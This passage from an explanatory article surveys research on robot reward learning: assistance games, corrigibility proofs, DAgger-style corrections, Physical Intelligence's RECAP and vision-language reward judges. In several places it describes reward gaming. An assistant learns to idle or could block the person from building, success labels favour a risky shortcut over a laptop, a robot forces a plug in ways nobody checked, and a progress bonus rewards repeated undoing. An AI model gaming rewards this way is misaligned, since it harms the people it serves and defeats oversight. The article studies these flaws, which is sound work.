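The researchers acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. A home contains so many unfamiliar things that a robot this cautious might do very little. The researchers expected that robots would need to go back to the designer with questions.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several rewards. The designer writes one for each training environment, and the robot combines them as independent evidence about a single true reward. A designer could write one reward for a kitchen with a laptop and another for a flat with a sleeping child, without having to find one that works in both.

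### The objection that the games are too hard to solve

Calculating the value of one question with two possible penalties takes a few lines of arithmetic, but a full game has long sequences of actions and many possible goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any assistance game can be rewritten as a POMDP for a single decision-maker, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. But each choice in the POMDP involves picking a rule for what the person would do under every possible θ. With ten actions and 20 values of θ, there are 10²⁰ such rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows θ. Even so, researchers could solve only small problems.

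*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Lawrence Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) took on an even harder version of the problem. It dropped the assumption that people know what they want, so the robot has to help someone who is still finding out. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan concluded that this approach had been too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and hadn't been very fruitful as theory either. By 2022 the default in AI was to train a reward model on comparisons and then train the AI to score highly on it, with no person acting alongside the machine.

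### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) addressed the first half of this complaint with an assistance game in the block-building video game Minecraft. The person and the assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. They build on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. People designed the houses for an earlier study, and the researchers kept some back for testing. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work, so the assistant can't keep a table of probabilities for them all.

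The team first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but it was no help when the plan was hidden. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best variant, which rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, built 7% of the house. The researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building.

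AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It adapts AlphaZero, the algorithm that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the score and the next position after each move. In an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero learns to predict them. Its network takes in the history of play and has four outputs: a policy, a value estimate, a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house, and a probability for each action the person might take next. Training works like this:

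1. The assistant plays many games at once with a simulated person, using a search to choose its actions.
2. At each step of the search, it picks an action that has scored well so far, that the policy recommends or that it has seldom tried. It draws the person's action from its own predictions.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goals it considers possible: Σ P(θ | history) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).
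4. When the search reaches a new situation, the value output estimates the reward still to come, and the search uses this to update its scores for the actions that led there.
5. After a batch of play, training moves the policy towards the actions that the search preferred, and the other three outputs towards the rewards, houses and human actions that actually occurred. An extra term stops the goal predictions from drifting towards the most recent houses.
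6. The updated network plays the next batch.

Uncertainty affects the assistant's behaviour through the averaging in step 3. Placing a block that has a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the chance is 30%, placing it is worth −0.4 points, so the assistant does better to wait until the person has built a little more.

The method needs a realistic simulated person, and the researchers compared eight. Two used reinforcement learning to build as well as possible, one of them with noise like the noisy-choice model's. Both finished almost the whole house within five minutes, while real people had finished 42% by then. The assistants trained with these two performed worst. Models that only imitated recordings of people built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with a model that starts from an imitation of five real players over 18 games and searches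 from there for good actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants by more familiar methods. One learned to predict what a builder would do next and acted only when it was confident, much as code-completion software does. The other started from that model and then learned to imitate recordings of an expert human assistant. The results with simulated people were:

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
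|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best PPO variant | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |
| Imitation plus search | None | 90% | 245 | – |
| Imitation plus search | Prediction | 90% | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation plus search | Imitation of an expert | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| Imitation plus search | AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

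The trained policy did just as well when the researchers turned off the search, so the assistant doesn't need search after training. It needs memory, though, since a version of the network that couldn't remember earlier moves built nothing useful.

Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built alone, with the expert-imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, giving the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero dug out the foundation once someone had marked the outline. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

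These results refute the claim that only toy versions of the game are solvable. They are weaker evidence that assistance games beat other ways of training an assistant, because the imitator learned from only nine recorded games of expert help and the researchers didn't test an assistant trained on human comparisons. The results are also a long way from a household robot. Training used a collection of finished houses to show what people tend to want, and no such collection exists for what families want. The simulator could also score each block exactly. A misplaced block can be removed in one move, so trying something and waiting for a correction works much better than it would for a robot carrying a glass of wine.

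### Two theoretical results from July 2026

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows how a robot that infers goals in the ordinary way can leave a person unable to correct it. The example also uses blocks. Two are already stacked, and the person adds one more before the robot does the same. Shape 1 needs both new blocks beside the stack, while Shape 2 needs one beside it and one on top. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

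Someone who wants shape 1 has to start beside the stack. Someone who wants shape 2 can start in either place, so the robot assumes that they start beside it half the time. If the robot's initial belief in shape 1 is b, then after seeing a block beside the stack its belief is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

For b = 0.2, this is only one third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes shape 2. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been even surer of shape 2. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants shape 1 can't get it, no matter how rational the robot assumes they are.

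The remedy is for the robot to treat the person's move as a signal. It imagines a person who considers how the ordinary robot, with some randomness in its choices, would respond to each move. For b = 0.2 and a randomness setting of β = 1, that person's expected points from the two blocks are:

| The person wants | First block beside | First block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Shape 2 | 1.32 | 1.76 |

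A perfectly rational person would therefore start beside the stack for shape 1 and on top of it for shape 2, so the robot would know the goal after one move. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible strategies for the whole game, provided that every goal has its own signal and that signalling has no downside for the person. The computing time grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

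The proof assumes that the person is perfectly rational and chooses moves to teach, that both players know the robot's starting belief, and that the true goal is on the robot's list. The result depends heavily on the first assumption. In the table, someone who wants shape 2 gains only 0.44 points by starting on top. A person who follows the noisy-choice model with β = 1 would start beside the stack about 39% of the time, and the robot would then be certain of the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac argue that their robot still gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do. That helps an owner who has learned the convention more than a guest who hasn't. Lazarski and Fisac checked the method by calculation on this two-shape example, without a physical robot or human participants.

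Where Lazarski and Fisac consider one task, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, consider a person and an assistant who interact for T rounds and have to learn to understand each other. In each round the person has a preference that the assistant can't see and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The researchers measure failure by "assistance regret":

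regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight) − (total reward obtained)

Finding the best pair of policies is hard because there are so many, 10²⁰ of them with ten preferences and ten actions for each player. But the problem has diminishing returns, meaning that another useful response adds less when the assistant already has more of them. Problems of this kind have fast approximate solutions that reach a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to give efficient algorithms whose regret, with α set to 1 − 1/e, grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, though halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, regret grows roughly as √T and halving the shortfall takes about four times as many rounds. The team also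 proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

This is a theoretical advance on a subject that Chan thought had yielded little, but its assumptions don't suit a home. The person has to run a learning algorithm too, working out a joint plan for both players and changing it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, whereas a household robot has to work out what the reward is. Each round consists of one action and one response, but clearing a table takes hundreds of movements under the same preferences, a case the researchers leave for later. The work also doesn't include the experiments needed to test the method on people or robots.

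## Training the policy directly on demonstrations, corrections and outcomes

Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for robots, teaches robot arms to fold shirts by training a VLA on recordings of people doing the task, then on people's corrections and on the robot's own attempts, which people have marked as successes or failures. The robots don't estimate what the shirts' owner wants, either as inferred weights like those of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers or as a belief about hidden preferences. If the policy ends up doing what people want, nobody needs a separate account of the goal. According to the company's *π∗0.6* (2025), demonstrations define a new behaviour, corrections refine the strategy, and practice perfects the behaviour.

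### Why copying isn't enough

Imitation, also called behaviour cloning, is the simplest part. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible, given what the robot observed at each moment:

maximise Σ log π(recorded action | observation)

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the policy takes action a after observation o. According to Physical Intelligence, getting a robot to succeed half the time this way isn't hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

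Small errors can lead to larger ones. Suppose the gripper closes on the wine glass a centimetre too high, so the glass tilts. No demonstrator carried a glass at that angle, so the policy is more likely to choose a bad action, which would take it even further from the recordings.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step in situations like those in the demonstrations, and T the number of steps in the task. A policy that recovered from every error would make about Tε errors per attempt. But if one error can lead to errors at every later step, the total can grow as T²ε, because there are T chances to make the first error and up to T steps after it. A two-minute attempt at ten steps a second has 1,200 steps, so with an ε of 1 in 10,000, Tε is 0.12 and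 T²ε is 144.

Robot arms can do even worse, because their actions vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable, because of the feedback between the world and an imperfect policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes committing to several actions at a time and collecting data that strays from the demonstrator's usual path. Physical Intelligence's VLAs already commit to several actions at a time. They output 50 actions at once, which is a second of movement, and typically carry out about the first 20 before using new observations.

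### Correcting the robot's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' own remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects data in the situations that the policy gets itself into:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy run, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

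They proved that, after enough rounds, the extra cost grows as uTε instead of T²ε, where ε is the error rate in situations that the policies themselves reach and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small for a plate left at an odd angle but very large for wine spilled in a keyboard, because no expert can undo the damage. If u is as large as T, the guarantee is no better than the one for plain imitation.

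Step 3 is also awkward for people, because someone who says how they would steer a car that doesn't respond gets no feedback on their steering. DAgger can instead carry out the expert's action with some probability at each step, but this makes the controls feel laggy and people overcorrect. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the policy drives until the person sees danger and takes over. The person then steers back to safety without interruption and returns control. Only the recovery goes into the training data.

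Kelly and colleagues tested this on weaving between stationary cars, in simulation and with a real car facing simulated obstacles. Each method started from 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-triggered version learned faster and more steadily. Ordinary DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time, and the researchers suspect that the lag spoiled the drivers' corrections. They warn that their method doesn't suit tasks where a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

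### How RECAP works

Even perfect corrections leave a robot about as slow as the people who teach it. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, the technical paper from Physical Intelligence, add practice through a method called RECAP. It starts with a VLA that has learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, followed by demonstrations of the task in question. Then:

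1. Robots attempt the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A value function, which is a separate and smaller network, learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. Software uses these predictions to calculate the advantage of each recorded action and labels it positive or negative.
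4. The VLA trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra text input.

The engineers can repeat the loop, though one round is often enough for a large improvement. The reward is the same for every task:

- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

In a successful attempt, the reward still to come is therefore minus the number of steps left. The value function rescales this to run from −1, for the longest attempts at the task, to 0, for success. It divides the range into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each. Training raises the probability of the bin that matches what happened, and the average over the bins, weighted by probability, gives the predicted value, V.

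To calculate an advantage, the software looks 50 steps ahead, or one second:

A = (total reward over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the robot is carrying the wine and the value function predicts that 400 steps remain, so V is −400 before rescaling. The rewards over the next 50 steps total −50. If 320 steps then remain, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the forecast. If it fumbles the glass and 420 steps remain, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 400 = −70.

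An action gets a positive label only if its advantage exceeds a threshold above zero. The team generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, only about 10% did. On a task where the robot often gains 50 steps on the forecast, an action that gains 30 could therefore get a negative label.

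The VLA receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" just before it produces its movements. In use, it always receives "Advantage: positive". Suppose a robot picked up a glass by the stem in 30% of its recorded attempts and by the bowl in the other 70%. Suppose also that 80% of the stem grasps were labeled positive, but only 20% of the bowl grasps were. Stem grasps then make up 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, of the positive examples. A policy that has learned to imitate each group accurately will therefore take the stem 63% of the time when given "Advantage: positive", up from 30% in the recorded attempts.

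During training, the software leaves out the label 30% of the time, so the VLA also learns how the robot behaves on average. This makes it possible to exaggerate the difference between average and good behaviour:

new probability of a ∝ π(a) × [π(a | positive) / π(a)]^β

The robot takes the stem 63% of the time with β = 1, as before, and 87% of the time with β = 2. High values can make the movements too aggressive, so the team mostly used β = 1 and otherwise kept to moderate values, such as 1.5 to 2.5.

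RECAP labels every action a person takes during a correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. These labels are right only if experts always correct well, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts vary in quality. The team therefore relies on corrections to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own practice to improve details such as speed.

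### What practice achieved

The researchers measured success rates and throughput (successes per hour). They compared the final policies with the same model before it had practised, when it had learned only from demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts without and with corrections | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 and 0 in each of two rounds | Throughput up by 50% |
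| Folding varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450 and 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 and 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking boxes | 600 seconds | 600 and 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |

Success rates exceeded 90% on most of the tasks, though not on the varied laundry. Box throughput fell after the first round of practice before it doubled. On T-shirts and shorts, two established algorithms, PPO and advantage-weighted regression, had much lower throughput than RECAP when trained on the same data.

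In longer runs, π∗0.6 made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs are stronger practical evidence than any so far from inferred rewards or assistance games, because the robots handled cloth, cardboard and hot liquid for hours. But people had to mark every attempt and reset the scene.

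One experiment comes close to testing whether people can change what a robot is trying to do. Before practice, the policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down when the shirt started in a certain position. The researchers changed the definition of success to require a centred collar facing up, and ran two rounds of 600 attempts. The new policy succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 corrected attempts among the data for this test, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from practice alone.

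The method removed an unwanted habit after somebody had noticed it and defined success to exclude it. With a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, 1,200 attempts could take up to 67 hours of robot time, so a family with a dozen such complaints would need a faster method.

### Learning from the moments before a takeover

A person who grabs the controls also shows that the robot was doing something wrong just beforehand. *Human-Assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang et al., 2025) uses this by marking the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and the rest, including the correction, as desirable. Training, which doesn't need a value function, then makes desirable actions more probable than they were under the old policy and undesirable ones less probable, with a penalty for changing the policy too much.

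The method also does not need two actions from the same situation, one good and one bad. Such pairs would be hard to collect because nobody can put the robot and a half-spilled glass back exactly as they were. Many VLAs output movements as tokens, much as a language model outputs words, but a token's probability is a poor guide to how far the arm will be from the right place. The method therefore gives more weight to good actions that are far from what the policy would do and to bad actions that are close to it.

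The June 2025 version of *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* reports results for four simulated tasks with 50 corrected attempts each. The paper's method raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 48%, while DAgger-style retraining resulted in 39%. On a real task, fitting a square piece over a stick, 20 corrected attempts raised success from 65% to 85%, and DAgger-style retraining made no difference. Each real-task result comes from 20 trials, so the gain is four more successes.

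The ten-action rule is crude because it covers only half a second on the real robot, which recorded 20 actions a second. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert a portafilter, the handled basket of an espresso machine, because it grasped the part at the wrong angle much earlier. If a person took over during the insertion, the rule would mark the bad grasp as desirable. A value function could correctly identify the grasp as the mistake if it had learned that such grasps lead to delays.

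### Practising the hardest few seconds

RECAP retrains billions of parameters after each batch of attempts. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced a lighter method that updates a small policy while the robot practises. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, freeze the VLA and train an extra network to compress its internal features into a short summary, the RL token. Two small networks use this summary. A critic predicts the total reward that a sequence of actions will earn, and an actor edits the sequence that the VLA proposes. The actor learns to minimise

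−(critic's prediction) + β × (distance from the VLA's proposal)²

The second term keeps the robot near behaviour that already works reasonably well, and removing it hurt performance more than any other change the team tried. The team also hid the VLA's proposal from the actor at random during training so that the actor wouldn't simply copy it.

A person chooses when to switch from the VLA to the small policy, corrects it if necessary and marks the result. The team used this method for the hardest parts of four tasks: driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. After 15 minutes to five hours of robot data, the success rate on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot did the hardest parts up to three times as fast.

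Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the median Ethernet insertion took 228 steps (4.6 seconds at 50 steps a second) before practice and 66 steps (1.3 seconds) afterwards, compared with 146 steps (2.9 seconds) for human operators. Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. DAgger achieved a similar success rate on this task but was limited to human speed.

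Part of the gain came from a behavior that no demonstrator had shown. If the plug misses, the robot keeps pressing and wiggles it until it slides in. The people marking the attempts approved of the plug being in the socket, but nobody asked them whether the pressing was acceptable. An attempt could be labeled a success even if the pressing slowly wore out the socket.

### Newer results

*BEE* (September 2026) addresses the same kind of precise task but drops RECAP's assumption that every correction is good. It proposes a model that predicts how a person would correct the VLA and how consistent the correction would be in each dimension of movement. For example, someone steering a glass away from a laptop might always move it to the left but vary its height. The policy then has to stay close to that direction but can find its own height. BEE's average success rate was 91.2%, compared with 57.5%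 for the RL token method.

Specialised training also no longer requires a separate model for each task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a single model that learned from the attempts collected for RECAP, each annotated with its speed and quality. It matched the specialists' success rates on laundry, espresso and boxes, and was sometimes faster. Since October, Physical Intelligence has let customers in a test programme upload data and fine-tune its models for their own robots, so these customers increasingly choose what to demonstrate.

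However, practising one task can make a policy worse at others. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to pick up household objects in simulation. Practising a single task made it worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. When it practised up to 144 tasks, methods that learned a value function raised its success rate by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 points with new objects. Copying only the successful attempts helped much less.

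These averages don't show that the method with the best overall results got worse at picking up wine bottles, which were not among the training objects. After 144 tasks, it picked them up only 12% of the time, well below the rate before practice. Another method, which left the VLA unchanged and used the value function to choose among 32 possible movements, reached 44%.

### What the success label leaves out

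In the RECAP experiments, people judged each attempt by several measures of quality, and the team combined their answers into one label. An attempt to make espresso counts as a failure if the coffee spills. A T-shirt folded with its collar down could pass the ordinary laundry test but fail the strict one. Anything the raters weren't asked to check affects the label only if it spoils something they were asked to check.

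If they check only that the glass has reached the kitchen, RECAP will favour the shortcut that passes over the laptop, as the engineer's hand-written reward did. At 50 steps a second, the shortcut takes 300 steps and the long route takes 500, so RECAP will tend to label trips over the laptop positive, including the one in 200 that spills wine on the keyboard.

Adding the laptop to the checklist may not be enough, because RECAP subtracts the same C for every failure, whether the robot has ruined a laptop or forgotten a fork. If C is worth 10,000 steps, one spill in 200 runs adds an average of 50 steps to the short route's penalty, for a total of 350. The long route, with one spill in 10,000 runs, has a total of 501. It gets the higher reward only if C is above about 41,000 steps, or nearly 14 minutes of the robot's time, and forgetting a fork would then carry the same penalty. The text label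 also omits the size of a mistake, since advantages of −70 and −7,000 both become "Advantage: negative".

Corrections can make up for some of this. An operator who steers the glass around the laptop produces a positive example even if laptops aren't on the checklist, and Action Preference Optimization would mark the robot's approach to the laptop as undesirable. But the operator has to care about the same things as the family, and an expert in folding shirts may know to protect a laptop but still throw away the child's drawing.

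This watching and marking takes a lot of human work. Amin and colleagues would like to automate jobs such as labelling, corrections and resets, and Xu and colleagues suggest using trained reward models for some of them. A vision-language model could mark the recordings, but somebody would still have to decide what it should check.

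## Letting a vision-language model judge the robot's attempts

In Physical Intelligence's RECAP experiments, people marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Watching 300 two-minute attempts takes ten hours, and people must label a new set whenever the policy changes. A vision-language model can watch many robots at once, day and night, and its training on images and text already lets it recognise a folded shirt or a cleared table. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of accurate rewards has severely limited reinforcement learning on real robots, because the options have been labelling by hand or using fragile reward functions that engineers tune by trial and error.

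### Scores, comparisons and code

A vision-language model can score a robot's progress on a task from video, choose the better of two attempts, or write a program that computes the reward. Progress scores are the most common, according to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026). Unlike a success label, a progress score can show that a robot is stuck or is undoing its earlier work.

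In Eureka (2023), an early system for writing code, a language model writes a batch of reward functions, a simulated robot trains on each, and the model writes the next batch starting from the best one. This discards what could be learned from the other functions. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps every function in a tree, along with the reasoning behind it and its training results. A search picks a branch that has done well or that it has seldom tried. The language model then adds or removes terms, adjusts their weights, borrows from the best functions elsewhere in the tree, reasons from the branch's history, or tries something quite different.

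Gao and colleagues tested this on 17 simulated tasks. For seven of them, they report average scores on a scale where 0 is the performance of a policy trained only on the bare measure of success and 1 is that of a policy trained on an expert's reward function. With GPT-4o writing the code, RF-Agent scored 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. Much of both scores comes from a single cabinet task on which the expert's reward barely worked. Without that task, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19, still above the expert's score of 1 but by much less.

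Both systems start from a measure of success that people have already written, such as forward speed, and search for a reward that trains a robot to do well on it. This saves engineering work but doesn't reveal what people want. It also takes a lot of computation, since RF-Agent could try up to 80 reward functions on each of the simpler tasks and 512 on each of the harder ones, training a policy for every one. And a program can use only the variables it has access to. A simulator provides a laptop's exact position, but a robot in a kitchen has to work that out from camera images.

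A vision-language model can compare a robot's attempts using only pictures. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, showed the model the last image of each attempt, so two attempts that both left the wine glass in the kitchen would look identical even if one had carried it over the laptop. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) adds the gripper's path to that image, drawn as a line that darkens from start to finish. The vision-language model first describes how well each image meets the goal, then picks one or reports no preference, and a reward model trains on these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. In simulation, the drawn paths made the choices about 15–20% more accurate. However, a line on a flat picture doesn't show height or depth, so a path over the laptop could look much like one that passes behind it.

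### Teaching a judge what failure looks like

A judge has to recognise failure, but most public robot recordings are of successes. Lee and colleagues started from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot, and made failures out of it in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and a complete failure if it was to clean the pot.
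- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that a finished task became an unfinished one.

A vision-language model then discarded examples whose instruction made no sense or whose score didn't fit the video. The team added recordings from RoboArena, where people had scored real attempts by robot policies, good and bad.

The scores run from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for a final state that meets every requirement. A score of 3 means good progress with something major missing, and 4 means one minor requirement is missing. The researchers chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies trained with a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained with the true reward, while those trained with a learned yes-or-no judgement did clearly worse. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale and are easier for people to apply consistently.

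The team trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with four and eight billion parameters, on 45,072 examples. They compared 22 models, including their own two, on 2,831 test examples that people had checked one by one. None of the test's task descriptions had appeared in training. The table gives the average distance between each model's score and the correct one.

| Model | Average error, in levels |
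|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last place) | 1.607 |

The general-purpose models here date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is already old. The models' accuracy also varied widely between sets of videos, and that may stay true for longer than the ranking. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 levels on one collection of recordings and by 1.37 on another, and RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot. Leaving the manufactured failures out of training raised the smaller model's error from 0.845 to 1.450, even though it still trained on RoboArena's real failures.

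Like people's success labels, these scores would be no lower if the robot carried the wine over the laptop without spilling any, because the scoring guide covers only the final state. The underlying model may have learned what wine does to keyboards, but this training doesn't teach it to apply that knowledge when it scores an attempt.

### Reading the score from a probability

Judges can also do without special training. An earlier method asked a model to write down a percentage of progress for each frame of a video, and open models did badly at it. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the trouble lay in producing numbers, not in following the video. They show the model the video so far, state that it shows a robot completing the task, and read off the probability that the model's next word would be "True":

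r = log p("True" | video so far, instruction)

If that probability climbs from 1% to 20% during an attempt, the score rises from −4.6 to −1.6, without the model having to generate any text.

On 497 successful attempts at 113 real tasks, the order of these scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the order of the frames, compared with 0.32 when the same eight-billion-parameter model wrote percentages. Any score that rose steadily with time would get a perfect 1 on this measure, whatever the video showed, so Chen and colleagues also paired videos with the wrong instructions. This lowered the average score from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a drop in probability from about 19% to under 1%. The method also separated 150 successes from 129 failures slightly better than a model trained for the purpose. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method did worse than written percentages, perhaps because Google's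 interface puts every question into a chat format.

### From better scores to better policies

In simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the success of policies that practised with it. They then had a real WidowX arm practise two tasks for 6,000 steps each, or at least 86 attempts, with a reward from one of three sources. They tested each resulting policy in 20 trials.

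| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The more accurate of the two models produced better policies, but neither did as well as a person. On the drawer task, the gap between the person and RoboReward was only two attempts out of 20, which could be chance, but the robot's failure to learn the monkey task from Gemini's judgments is hard to attribute to chance.

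*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave the policy a new score every ten steps, whereas RoboReward had scored each attempt once, at the end. The team trained three separate judges from the same open model. One picks which of two frames is closer to the goal, one estimates progress in tenths, and one decides whether the task is complete. The progress labels are based on elapsed time, so a frame 70% of the way through a successful recording is labeled as 70% progress.

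In simulation, the starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. Practice with the progress judge raised this to 58.9%, close to the 60.7% reached with the simulator's own reward. Practice with RoboReward and TOPReward lowered it to 53.4% and 51.1%, respectively. The differences are only a few points, with one training run per judge, and RoboReward was trained to score finished attempts, so these results are weak evidence for ranking the judges. Still, the drops suggest that a judge that does well on a benchmark can fail to help a policy that trains on its scores.

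Wu and colleagues' tests on two real robots are more convincing. They used the progress judge to sort 60 recorded attempts at each of four tasks. They duplicated the best attempts, trimmed others soon after their highest score, discarded the worst, and trained the policy to imitate what remained. Success rose on all four tasks, by 12 to 80 percentage points over 60 trials each. When the original model sorted the attempts without special training, success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%, but success at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 8% to 95%, compared with 88% using the trained judge.

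### When progress goes backwards

Progress labels based on elapsed time keep rising even when a robot drops a bottle and spends several seconds getting back to where it was. In October, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) published a benchmark in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* with 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing, and then recovers. People marked the frames where each mistake happens, and the correct progress score falls during those frames before rising again.

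The team's judge keeps a memory of earlier frames and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. It then picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate, rather than averaging, because if a picture could belong to either the first or the third stage of a task, the average would put the robot in the second, where it certainly isn't. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes, the judge's average error was 3.3 percentage points of progress. Taking the middle of the predicted distribution instead raised the error to 6.0 points. SARM, an earlier judge trained on the same labels, had an error of 3.5 points and was slightly better at putting moments in the right order, so the new judge's main advantage was a much steadier score.

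Wang and colleagues didn't test RoboReward or TOPReward, so their results don't show how well either would track a robot's recovery from a mistake. Every recording in the benchmark also ends in success. The labels treat a mistake as a few seconds of lost progress, which is reasonable for a dropped parcel but would badly understate the damage from wine spilled into a keyboard.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

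A progress score invites engineers to pay the robot a bonus whenever the score rises. Suppose a judge gives 0 when a cup is on the table and 1 when it is in the sink, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A robot puts the cup in the sink, takes it out and puts it back:

| Step | Score before and after | Bonus for rises only | Shaping reward | Weight from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
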